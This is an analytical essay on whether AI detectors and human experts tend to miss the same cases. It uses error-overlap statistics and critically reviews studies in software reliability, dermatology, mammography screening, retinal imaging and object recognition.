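Two observers might examine a set in which 90 per cent of the cases are easy, with a miss probability of 0.02, and 10 per cent are hard, with a miss probability of 0.5. Each observer misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 6.8 per cent, of the cases. The expected joint miss rate is 6.8 per cent squared, or 0.46 per cent, but the actual joint rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5 per cent. The overlap ratio is 5.5 and kappa is 0.33, close to the 5.6 and 0.30 for the retinal detector and specialist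 that Chia and colleagues compared. Yet among the hard cases alone, the observers' misses overlap no more than chance predicts.

A detector and a radiologist do not come from one population, and a case may be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. Each case then has two difficulties, and their covariance replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one observer tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy:

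joint miss rate = detector's miss rate × reader's miss rate + covariance of their difficulties

The next table uses the same numbers as the example, so a tenth of the cases are hard for the detector, a tenth are hard for the reader, and each misses 6.8 per cent overall. Only the overlap between their hard cases changes.

| Share of the reader's hard cases that are also hard for the detector | Joint miss rate | Overlap ratio |
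|---|---|---|
| All | 2.54% | 5.5 |
| Half | 1.38% | 3.0 |
| A tenth, as chance would give | 0.46% | 1.0 |
| None | 0.23% | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, the detector and the expert share fewer misses than they would if they failed independently. Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods can make simultaneous failures rarer, and people pair radiologists with machines in the hope of the same effect. People who expect detectors and experts to miss the same cases are in effect predicting what the top two rows describe.

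Making both observers more accurate can increase the share of misses they have in common. If the two observers in the top row of the table missed no easy cases, each would miss 5 per cent of all cases and they would jointly miss 2.5 per cent. The overlap ratio would rise to 10, and they would share half of their misses instead of 37 per cent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

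The formulas describe averages over many pairs of observers, and a single pair can share more or fewer misses than the average. A trained network normally classifies the same image the same way every time, so each case has a difficulty of either 0 or 1 for that network. The covariance formula still holds, but the result for one network may not predict the result for another well.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. They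 then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together, and simultaneous failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, according to the passage Ganssle quotes on his engineering blog. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

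The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble. Some parts may have been harder than others, but Knight and Leveson also suspected that people who work separately tend to make the same mistakes, such as mishandling boundary conditions. In the model, an input's "difficulty" is how often a population fails on it, so the term covers both explanations.

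### Do experts struggle with the images that defeat networks?

Cino and colleagues trained five convolutional networks to sort dermatoscopic images into eight diagnoses, including melanoma, two other skin cancers and ordinary moles, and tested each image only on networks that had not trained on it. All five got the same 823 images wrong. To find out how many such images chance would produce, the researchers shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, keeping its number of errors the same. The shuffled data usually contained between 0 and 3 images that all five got wrong.

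Modest differences in difficulty between cases are enough to create a gap that large. Five independent observers with the difficulties in the worked example would all miss the same 0.31 per cent of cases, more than 2,000 times what their average miss rate predicts. The networks were also trained on the same collection of images, and three of the five were different sizes of a single design, which could also have made them fail together. The 823 images therefore show that the networks' errors were not independent, but they can't show whether a person would find the same images hard.

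Cino and colleagues asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 of the hard images and 80 control images that all five networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists worked independently and did not see the correct labels.

| | Hard images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis correct | 29.6% (45 of 152) | 66.2% (49 of 74) |
| Melanomas recognised by the majority | 53% (31 of 58) | 90% (9 of 10) |
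| Agreement with the labels (Cohen's kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa, a version for several observers) | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The dermatologists also did worse on the images that the networks got wrong, with an error rate of 70 per cent, compared with 34 per cent on the controls. The totals in the table are smaller than 190 and 80 because the analysis covers only images with a majority diagnosis. If the remaining images counted as failures, the error rates would be 76 and 39 per cent, so leaving them out does not create the gap.

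The mix of diagnoses doesn't explain the dermatologists' lower accuracy on the hard images either. Melanomas made up more than a third of the hard images but only about one in seven of the controls. If the hard images had contained the same mix as the controls, and accuracy on each diagnosis had stayed the same, the dermatologists' overall accuracy on them would have been about 24 per cent rather than 30.

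The size of the gap is partly due to how Cino and colleagues chose the images. They compared images on which every network failed with images on which every network succeeded, and left out the rest. A dermatologist and a single network would overlap less than this comparison suggests. The melanoma figures are also uncertain, because a result of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 56 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

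Image quality seems to explain only some of the shared failures, although Cino and colleagues call it a primary driver. The dermatologists struggled with 18 of the 270 images because the images were blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 had been in the hard group, they would have made up less than a tenth of it. A computer search for blur found 18 more poor images among the 50 blurriest in the collection, so the problem extends beyond the images the dermatologists saw. But most of the hard images were apparently sharp enough to diagnose, and elsewhere in the paper Cino and colleagues say that image quality only partly explains the errors and that the rest is an open question.

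Wrong labels can create false joint misses, and selecting the images that every network gets wrong concentrates them. Suppose 250 of 25,000 images are mislabelled, and five good networks all give the true diagnosis for 200 of those. The networks would be marked wrong on all 200, which would make up nearly a quarter of a pool of 823 unanimous failures, although only 1 per cent of the collection was mislabelled.

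Two pieces of evidence count against label error as the main explanation. Cino and colleagues traced the source of the labels for 254 of the 823 hard images, and in 245 of them a laboratory had examined the tissue under a microscope. This leaves more than two thirds of the hard images unchecked. The dermatologists' agreement with one another is stronger evidence. If the images had been clear and the labels wrong, the dermatologists should have agreed with one another and disagreed with the labels. Instead, their agreement with one another fell as well, which suggests that many of the images were ambiguous.

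Cino and colleagues use their result to reinterpret an earlier study, in which doctors were less accurate on images that an AI system had misclassified. The system may have misled the doctors, but they might have done just as badly without it because the images were hard. The same doubt applies to Sossavi and colleagues' staged double readings.

The skin images also show a large difference between people and networks. The dermatologists' majority recognised 31 of the 58 melanomas that all five networks had misclassified, so having these dermatologists review the networks' diagnoses would have corrected more than half of those errors. For basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, the majority recognised none of 14 hard cases, compared with 5 of 8 controls. But the majority diagnosed 5 of the 14 as squamous cell carcinoma, which also needs treatment. Those five diagnoses would have been correct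 if the task had been only to say whether cancer was present, so the overlap in wrong diagnoses probably overstates the overlap in missed cancers.

### Do detectors struggle with findings that experts overlook?

Jiang and colleagues started instead from cancers that radiologists had overlooked. They studied 729 cancers from Australia's breast screening programme, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Every woman had an earlier mammogram that both radiologists had passed as normal. Experienced reviewers compared the earlier and later mammograms and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible at the earlier screen and overlooked. The rest had shown no sign or signs too slight to act on.

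The two networks in the study, GMIC and GLAM, examine a whole mammogram and then analyse suspicious patches in more detail. GMIC found 83.0 per cent of the overlooked cancers and 89.5 per cent of the others. GLAM found 79.8 and 87.3 per cent respectively. Both networks missed the overlooked cancers about 1.6 times as often as the rest, which shows a modest link between the cancers that radiologists overlook and those that the networks miss.

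The networks in the study by Jiang and colleagues almost certainly read the later mammograms, on which radiologists had found every cancer. GMIC found about 89 per cent of the cancers that reviewers could not see on the earlier mammogram even with the pathology report in front of them, and a network is unlikely to have done that from the earlier images. The study therefore contains no cancers that both radiologists and a network missed on the same image. Nor does it support the paper's suggestion that adding GMIC to double reading could catch more than 82 per cent of the cancers that radiologists now overlook. It does show that cancers overlooked at one screen were still somewhat harder for a network to find at a later one, after they had had more time to grow.

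Size accounts for only part of this. GMIC detected 88 per cent of tumours up to 2 centimetres across and 95 per cent of those of 5 centimetres or more, but it did worse on the overlooked cancers than on even the group with the smallest tumours. Jiang and colleagues suggest the overall texture of the mammogram as another possible reason. In a preliminary study, a classifier that used only this texture barely distinguished overlooked cancers from normal breasts, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For detected cancers, it scored 0.65.

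They also asked two radiologists to draw boxes around each cancer, and treated poor agreement between the boxes as a sign that the cancer was hard to locate. Among the overlooked cancers, GMIC found 44 of the 51 whose boxes matched almost perfectly and 33 of the 42 whose boxes matched poorly. GLAM found 43 and 31, respectively. Both models found a smaller share of the cancers whose boxes matched poorly, which fits the shared-difficulty argument, but the groups are small and the differences could easily be due to chance.

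Training also changed how difficult images were for a network. GMIC missed 31 per cent of the overlooked cancers before Jiang and colleagues retrained it on Australian mammograms, and 17 per cent afterwards. The images stayed the same, so their difficulty cannot have depended only on the images themselves. But GMIC's misses on the other cancers fell by a similar proportion, so it was still about one and a half times as likely to miss an overlooked cancer as one of the others.

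The Norwegian review *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screens. It avoids the problem of the later mammogram because the detector scored the same images that the radiologists had read at the earlier screen. Three radiologists then reviewed those images, knowing where the cancer was but not what the detector had marked.

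| What the radiologists saw in hindsight | Cancers | Detector marked the right place |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious finding | 8 | 5 |
| A subtle finding that would not necessarily justify a recall | 10 | 5 |
| A non-specific sign that did not justify a recall | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing that called for a recall | 19 | 1 |

The bottom row is the best evidence in this study for a limit that people and machines share. In the 19 cases where the radiologists could see nothing suspicious even in hindsight, the detector marked the right place only once. But some of these may not have been misses. Doctors diagnosed 17 of the 19 more than a year after the screen, and the review suggests that most were fast-growing tumours not yet visible on the scan.

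The other three rows are a fairer test, and they show only partial overlap. The detector marked 15 of the 27 cancers that had left some trace and missed 12, or 44 per cent. In a larger study that the review cites, an earlier version of the same detector located 83 of 143 cancers with obvious or slight signs and missed the other 42 per cent. The detector thus missed a large minority of the visible cancers that radiologists had missed. Since the Norwegian review included no cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, it cannot show whether 44 per cent is higher than the detector's usual miss rate.

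The detector gave its highest score to 17 cancers, 37 per cent of the total, but it marked the right place in only 11 of them, which weakens the evidence that it and the radiologists miss different cases. In four of the 17, the radiologists had seen nothing suspicious in hindsight. A high score for the wrong part of the breast might still lead to a recall and further tests that uncover the cancer, but the detector would not have located it.

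According to the review, an earlier version of the detector had correctly marked 37 cancers on ordinary mammograms that other radiologists had classed as showing no sign of cancer. If it did not mark them correctly just by chance, some images contain information that a network can use and radiologists do not notice.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, may offer more direct evidence of shared misses, but at most one example. They gave 300 retinal photographs to 47 ophthalmologists, five trained graders who were not doctors, and a detector. They list six photographs in which, they write, all three groups consistently missed diabetic retinopathy. However, their results show that the detector missed only one of the 45 photographs with retinopathy serious enough for a referral. The list probably consists of photographs that people missed,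 since Li and colleagues describe their sample images as ones that human participants misclassified.

They also classified the findings that people and the detector missed, and the two lists look alike for age-related macular degeneration. Bleeding under the retina was the most common finding in both, accounting for 6 of the 12 photographs that gave people trouble and 5 of the 7 that the detector missed. We would expect this if such bleeding is hard to recognise, but similar lists do not prove that the photographs were the same.

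For glaucoma, however, the same study is strong evidence against shared misses. More than a fifth of the human participants missed the damage in 29 of the 46 photographs that showed it, often because it was borderline. The detector missed only one.

The five retinal specialists who set the reference standard by majority missed the disease in 45 of their 223 individual verdicts on the positive retinopathy photographs, or about 20 per cent. The detector missed only one positive photograph, but it raised 19 false alarms among the 255 photographs without referable retinopathy, compared with one from the ophthalmologists' majority verdict. With a higher operating threshold, the detector would probably have missed more disease, and some of the extra misses might have been photographs that the specialists also found hard.

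## The case that machines and experts miss different cases

Radiologists get tired, search only part of an image, and may overlook a tumour one day that they would report on another. A detector has none of these weaknesses, but the image may be the only information it has. A radiologist can compare the image with last year's mammogram and may know that the patient came in because she felt a lump. People who expect detectors and experts to miss different cases think that these differing weaknesses cause many of the misses, and that each should therefore catch some of the tumours the other misses.

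The argument depends partly on how many human misses are lapses, which have more to do with the reader's attention than with the tumour. A detector should find tumours missed this way about as often as it finds any others. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, each cancer that the group of radiologists had missed in their daily work could be seen by at least one of them in the laboratory.

### Cancers that radiologists had overlooked

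*Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022) studied 204 women with cancer who had also had a mammogram within the previous three years. Two radiologists compared the earlier and later images. They found that 34 of the earlier mammograms showed a cancer that the original reading had missed, and another 33 showed a faint sign that would not necessarily have justified a recall. Lunit Insight, a commercial detector, marked the right place in 27 of the 34 missed cancers and 18 of the 33 faint signs. The two mammograms were about two years apart on average, so some of these women might have been diagnosed much earlier.

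Five of the 27 cancers showed up as architectural distortion, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape without forming a distinct lump. Radiologists often miss this sign, but the program found all five. One of the five women had cancer in her bones by the time doctors diagnosed her, ten months later.

The 7 missed cancers that the program also failed to mark were all asymmetries, areas where one breast looks denser than the other. Five were visible in only one of the two standard views. At least one of the asymmetries was new, which a radiologist could have noticed by looking at an older mammogram. The program judged each mammogram on its own. But the new asymmetry was still missed in the original reading, so having older images doesn't guarantee that a reader will benefit from them.

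Park and colleagues' method could not identify cancers that only a detector can find. If the two radiologists saw nothing on an earlier mammogram, any mark from the program counted as a false alarm, even one exactly where the tumour later appeared. The program marked 12 of these 137 mammograms.

Studies of interval cancers usually report lower detection rates. The ASCO Post's *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis* describes a study in which a detector located nearly a third of these cancers on the earlier scan. Radiologists had read the scan of one patient, a 41-year-old woman, as negative. Ten months later she had a lump in her left breast that proved to be a fast-growing cancer. According to RSNA's *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers*, the detector had marked the spot on the original images with scores of 81 and 75.

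A University of Cambridge study tested a commercial AI detector on mammograms that two human readers had cleared before the cancer was found. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* reports that the detector, set to raise few false alarms, flagged nearly one in four of the cancers. It marked the right place in almost three quarters of those, or a little under a fifth of all the cancers.

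These low rates don't mean the detectors repeated the radiologists' mistakes on all the other cancers, because some of the tumours were probably not yet visible at screening, as in the Norwegian review. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* also lists dense tissue, subtle signs and reading errors among the reasons screening misses cancer. A detector can make up only for the reading errors and perhaps some of the subtle tumours.

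### Cancers that detectors leave unmarked

Woo and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of Lunit Insight on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers, and counted a cancer as missed if the program did not mark its location. Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* (2025) reports that the program missed 154, or 14 per cent. Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the program had missed, judged 95 of the 154 actionable, meaning suspicious enough to follow up.

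Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* describes a 42-year-old woman with no symptoms whose mammogram showed an irregular mass about a centimetre across, with spikes running into the surrounding tissue. All three radiologists called the mass suspicious, but the program did not mark it.

The researchers also looked for the reason behind each of the 95 actionable misses:

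| Reason for the miss | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Dense tissue lay over the tumour | 56 |
| The tumour was outside the main gland tissue | 22 |
| The only sign was architectural distortion | 12 |
| The only sign was faint, shapeless specks of calcium | 5 |

The miss rate also varied with the type of tumour. The program missed 17.2 per cent of luminal cancers, the most common kind, which respond to hormones; 14.5 per cent of triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors doctors usually test for; and only 9 per cent of HER2-enriched cancers. Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, explains in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that HER2-positive cancers often come with calcium specks, which are easier to see, while hormone-sensitive cancers tend to look subtler. The women whose cancers the program missed were also younger, averaging 49.7 years compared with 55.1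 for those whose cancers it found, according to Hall (2025), in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*. Their tumours were more often no larger than 2 centimetres (82 per cent, compared with 61 per cent of those the program found).

Much of this fits shared difficulty just as well, since dense tissue and small size also make cancers harder for radiologists to find. The 22 cancers outside the main gland tissue, most often in the fat behind the gland or under the nipple, look more like a weakness specific to the program. In Park and colleagues' study, 4 of the program's 7 misses were also in the fat in front of or behind the gland, but those four were also missed in the original readings.

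The most useful figure for the overlap comes from Song, where radiologists also missed about a third of the 154 cancers that the program missed and caught the other 100 or so. That overlap is still larger than expected by chance, unless the radiologists missed at least a third of all the cancers in the study.

Lowering the threshold does not always remove such misses. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, includes a study of another detector, Transpara, with a threshold so low that it raised a false alarm on 4,438 of 9,581 mammograms. Transpara still missed 7 of 68 cancers. Six of those seven were spiky masses in dense breasts, and radiologists learn to look for spikes as a classic sign of cancer.

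*Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2022) examined how much a radiologist gains from knowing more about the patient. Two radiologists working together reviewed the current mammograms, any earlier mammograms and the symptoms of 392 women with breast cancer. The program Lunit Insight had only the current images. It marked nothing in 57 of the women, and the radiologists identified the correct site in 27 of these. The radiologists saw nothing in 36 women, and the program was right in 4 of those.

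One of the 27 was a 53-year-old woman who had felt a lump in her left breast. The mammogram showed a smooth, oval mass 3.7 centimetres across, and the program gave it a score of 0.85 out of 100. Choi and colleagues suspect that it scored low because its well-defined edge made it look harmless. In 13 of the 27 women, the radiologists noticed a change since an earlier mammogram, and 10 women had symptoms. Three women are in both groups, so the radiologists found the other 7 cancers without either clue.

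Choi and colleagues conclude that earlier mammograms and symptoms greatly improved the radiologists' accuracy, but their analysis probably exaggerates both effects. They recorded an earlier mammogram as influential only if the radiologists saw that the lesion was new or had changed. A cancer that the radiologists couldn't see could hardly meet that definition, so their accuracy was bound to look better in the "influential" group. The radiologists also agreed better with the pathology results on where the cancer was when the woman had symptoms (a kappa of 0.92, compared with 0.74 without). But the program, which had no information about symptoms, also agreed better in those cases (0.78, compared with 0.64), probably because cancers that cause symptoms are easier to see.

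They also point out that in 22 of the 27 women, the program's highest score was in the right location, although it was below the threshold of 10. However, their list of cases gives the location only by side of the body, which a guess would get right about half the time. Only 7 of the 27 scores were above 5, and 13 were below 1. Halving the threshold would therefore have flagged about a quarter of these cancers, but not the 3.7-centimetre mass.

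Radiologists cannot see some of the cancers that detectors miss. Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on the mammograms of 414 women with breast cancer, and EMJ's *AI Misses Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers, Study Finds* reports that it missed 127. Two radiologists judged 59 of those 127 to be invisible on the mammogram. The other 68 were visible, so a careful reader might have caught them. The radiologists also judged 2 of the 287 cancers that the detector found to be invisible, which means the detector found only 2 of the 61 cancers they could not see.

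Diffusion-weighted MRI measures how water moves through tissue, and tumours tend to restrict that movement. From these scans alone, two radiologists, perhaps the same two observers as before, identified 83.5 and 79.5 per cent of the cancers that the detector had missed. They did well because they had a better image for the purpose, so this result is little evidence of whether people and machines miss different things on the same mammogram.

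Detectors sometimes find cancers that radiologists cannot see. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* describes 40 of them. All but one of the women had dense breasts, and the tumours averaged 17 millimetres across on ultrasound. About half of the women had no symptoms, and their cancers were found only through ultrasound screening. Because the paper collects only successes, it shows that such cancers exist but not how common they are. Kim and colleagues' figure of 2 in 61 suggests that they are uncommon, at least when radiologists judge which cancers are invisible in a study set made up entirely of cancer patients.

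### Cancers on which reader and detector disagreed

Van Winkel and colleagues compared cancers missed by AI with cancers missed by radiologists. They started with 1,829 mammography exams from six European institutions, including 421 with cancer. Thirty-nine radiologists had read the exams for earlier studies. A cancer counted as AI-missed if the AI program, Lunit Insight, scored it below 10 and at least one radiologist had recalled the woman. It counted as human-missed if the program scored it at 10 or above and at least one radiologist had not recalled her. After exclusions, 15 AI-missed and 11 human-missed cancers remained, and 14 radiologists described what they could see in each.

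| | Missed by the detector | Missed by a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 15 | 11 |
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Readings that found no visible lesion | 29% | 16% |
| Readings that called cancer very likely | 20% | 32% |
| Readings that noted suspicious calcium specks | 14% | 29% |

The cancers that people missed were larger and looked more suspicious than those the detector missed. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people overlooked them, while the detector more likely responded to the cancers it missed but scored them too low. That would fit the idea that people have lapses and machines do not. Missing a larger tumour may also be more serious, although size is only one part of severity.

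The sample cannot measure the overlap because it leaves out cancers that the detector and every radiologist missed. The same 26 cancers could have come from a pair that shared hardly any misses or nearly all of them.

The definition of a miss is also very loose. Between 3 and 14 radiologists read each exam, depending on which earlier study it came from, and it took only one reader disagreeing with the AI for a cancer to count as a miss. A cancer could therefore count as AI-missed even if 13 of 14 radiologists missed it too. This rule should have produced many more than 11 human-missed cancers. If three radiologists each missed only 5 per cent of the 421 cancers, independently of one another, about 60 would have been missed by at least one of them. The real selection may have been stricter than the paper's description.

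The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. They come from 210 readings of the 15 cancers and 154 readings of the 11, but 14 readings of one tumour provide less evidence than readings of 14 different tumours. Van Winkel and colleagues also used McNemar's test on these readings, which requires matched pairs, although the two groups contain different cancers. The size comparison avoids some of these problems and has a p-value of 0.0014, but it combines measurements from two views of the same tumour. A single radiologist measured each lesion where most of the readers thought it was, because the records did not give its confirmed location.

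A more serious problem is that 10 of the 11 cancers that humans missed came from one hospital, in Padua, which supplied only 2 of the 15 that the detector missed. Comparing human and machine misses therefore also means comparing Padua with the other sites. If the tumours from Padua were larger, that alone could explain the difference in size. Van Winkel and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but could not explain it.

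Another radiologist might also have caught many of the human-missed cancers. When the 14 readers rated how likely these cases were to be malignant, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.05). When opinions vary that much, any second observer will find some of the cancers that the first one missed. The study has no human baseline to show whether the detector adds more than a second human reader would.

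Van Winkel, Park, Choi, Woo and their colleagues all tested versions of Lunit Insight. The findings they share, such as the program's tendency to miss small tumours, may therefore be evidence about one product more than about detectors in general.

### How much each adds to the other

Three studies nearly provide all four counts needed to measure the overlap. One is Choi and colleagues' comparison. The second comes from a screening trial in Malmö, Sweden, in which 14,768 women had both an ordinary mammogram and tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. AuntMinnie's *AI finds cancer on mammography but falls short of double reading* reports that radiologists found 95 cancers on the mammograms and another 41 only on tomosynthesis. A detector that analysed the mammograms found 71 of the 95 and 18 of the 41.

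The third study, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, covers women who had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. Of the 454 new cancers, 205 were found on mammograms by both the radiologists and the detector, and 145 were missed by both. Other methods, such as ultrasound, MRI or physical examination, revealed the cancers that the radiologists missed.

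| | Malmö trial | Cancer survivors | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 136 | 454 | 392 |
| Missed by the detector | 47 | 183 | 57 |
| Missed by the radiologists | 41 | 211 | 36 |
| Missed by both | 23 | 145 | about 30 |
| Expected by chance | 14 | 85 | 5 |
| Overlap ratio | 1.6 | 1.7 | about 6 |
| Found only by the detector | 18 | 66 | 4 |
| Found only by the radiologists | 24 | 38 | 27 |

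(The joint misses in Choi and colleagues' study are approximate because the radiologists or the program sometimes marked the wrong place.)

In all three studies, the detector and the radiologists shared more misses than chance would predict. The overlap ratio for the cancer survivors looks modest, but it could not have exceeded 2.2 with so many misses. In two of the studies, though, each also found many cancers that the other missed. Acting on every cancer that either found would have raised the total from the radiologists' 95 to 113 in the Malmö trial, and from 243 to 309 among the survivors. In Choi and colleagues' study, it would have added only 4, perhaps because those radiologists knew more about their patients and missed fewer cancers.

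The 136 Malmö cancers exclude any that radiologists missed on both the mammogram and tomosynthesis. The detectors in the interval-cancer studies missed most such cancers, so including them would probably have added more cancers missed by both the detector and the radiologists than cancers found only by the detector.

A detector and a radiologist can miss many of the same cancers and still be useful together. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 of 100 cancers, 10 because the image shows too little and 10 through lapses of attention. A detector misses the same 10 hard cancers and 9 of the other 90, including one that the radiologist overlooked. They then share 11 misses, nearly three times the 3.8 expected by chance. But the detector still finds 9 of the radiologist's 20 misses, and the radiologist finds 8 of the detector's 19.

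The same pattern appears in a study at Massachusetts General Hospital. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Detects Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers Previously Undetected by Radiologists*, a detector found about 90 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found on tomosynthesis, but only 32 per cent of those they had missed. It was therefore almost seven times as likely to miss a cancer that radiologists had missed as one they had found. Someone could cite that ratio as evidence that detectors and radiologists find the same cancers difficult, or the 32 per cent as evidence that their strengths are complementary.

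A detector can also find cancers that a reader missed just by flagging a lot of people. A program that flagged a tenth of all women at random would include about a tenth of the radiologist's missed cancers. The detector in the Malmö trial did much better. It gave its highest score to 10.1 per cent of the exams, and in these it correctly located 44 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had missed on the mammograms. But it flagged 1,493 exams to find 89 cancers in total, so a hospital that recalled all of those women would examine many who did not have cancer.

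Finding a different set of cancers helps patients only if somebody acts on the result. In Sossavi and colleagues' staged double readings, the second reader dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had flagged, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the detector. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres.

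## Error overlap in object recognition and between AI models

Few medical studies show how similar two experts' misses are, so it is hard to say whether a detector's misses are unusual. Experiments on recognising everyday objects provide that baseline. People and neural networks independently classify the same photographs, and the researchers know the correct answers from existing labels.

### People and networks on the same pictures

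Geirhos and colleagues, who introduced error consistency, compared people with 16 standard convolutional networks and with CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks sort pictures into 1,000 narrower categories, so the researchers averaged the probabilities for all the dog breeds, for example, to get a probability for "dog".

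Two people judged ordinary photographs. People and networks were both right about 96 per cent of the time, which left few mistakes to compare, so ten people also judged three sets of altered pictures: 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures. Cue-conflict pictures combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An answer counted as correct if it named the shape.

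On the cue-conflict pictures, the average kappa between two people was 0.33. Between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was only 0.07. CORnet-S, which was built to resemble a brain, did no better, and AlexNet, an older network from 2012, scored 0.08. But the kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.71, so those two networks made nearly the same mistakes.

The line drawings gave a similar result, with kappas between people and networks close to zero. Kappas were higher for the silhouettes, especially for the networks that were most accurate on ImageNet. On all three sets, mistakes were even more similar between networks than between people. The most similar pair of networks had a kappa of 0.79 despite quite different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely recognise objects in different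 ways.

### How much of the gap comes from unequal accuracy?

The networks were far less accurate than the people on the altered pictures, and kappa cannot be high when accuracies differ widely. The next table shows the average accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues' figures imply, and the highest kappa possible for a person and a network with those accuracies.

| Pictures | People correct | Networks correct | Highest possible kappa |
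|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

(The paper's text gives the networks 54 per cent on silhouettes, but the accuracies it lists for them average 45.)

Kappa therefore had to be close to zero on the line drawings, even if people had recognised every drawing that the networks recognised. The silhouettes, which gave the highest kappas, also had by far the highest limit. The limit for two people on the cue-conflict pictures averages about 0.77, so comparing 0.33 with 0.07 is much less fair than it looks.

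The odds ratio has no such limit. With the average accuracies above, a kappa of 0.07 means that a typical person recognised about 90 per cent of the cue-conflict pictures that ResNet-50 got right and 75 per cent of those it got wrong. When a second person replaces ResNet-50 in the comparison, the figures are about 85 and 52 per cent.

| Pair, on cue-conflict pictures | Kappa | Approximate odds ratio |
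|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 | 5 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 3 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 60 |

People's mistakes are somewhat more similar to other people's than to the network's, but the two networks' mistakes are very similar to each other on either measure.

Unequal accuracy may also explain why a network that relied more on shape had a higher kappa with people. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which led them to rely more on shape. The one that relied on shape most had a kappa of 0.20 with people, about three times ResNet-50's. Its mistakes may have been more like people's, but a network that relies on shape also gets more cue-conflict pictures right, which raises the highest kappa it can reach.

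Geirhos and colleagues also found the gap on ordinary photographs, where people and networks were about equally accurate, which partly answers this objection. But that result is weak evidence on its own because it is based on two observers and very few mistakes.

### Larger training sets and newer designs

Geirhos and a larger group repeated the comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), with 90 observers, 17 sets of altered pictures and 85,120 individual judgements. They had to collect much of the human data again because different people had seen different pictures in an earlier experiment, so their mistakes couldn't be compared picture by picture.

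Klein and colleagues later reanalysed these data, which cover 52 networks, and added confidence intervals. They still found that people's mistakes were more similar to other people's than to any network's. The network closest to people was a version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Its kappa with individual people was significantly above zero for most types and strengths of distortion.

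The networks listed just after CLIP had trained on the full ImageNet, while most of the others had used only part of it. That fits the idea that more training data makes a network's mistakes more like those of humans. But CLIP was also much more accurate than the other networks on sketches and cue-conflict pictures, so its kappa could reach a higher value.

Every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so there is little support for claiming that one network is slightly more humanlike than the next. A comparison between the top and the bottom of the list may hold, because the broad order was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, CLIP again came first, but any of several others could have been second.

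The confidence intervals do not correct for unequal accuracy, which affected many of the comparisons between people and networks in the 2021 data. Klein and colleagues considered leaving out the worst mismatches, but then each network would have faced a different test. They recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time, so that kappa equals the share of human results a network would have to copy. Unequal accuracy would still limit kappa, which cannot exceed 0.2 if people are right half the time and a network is right 90 per cent of the time.

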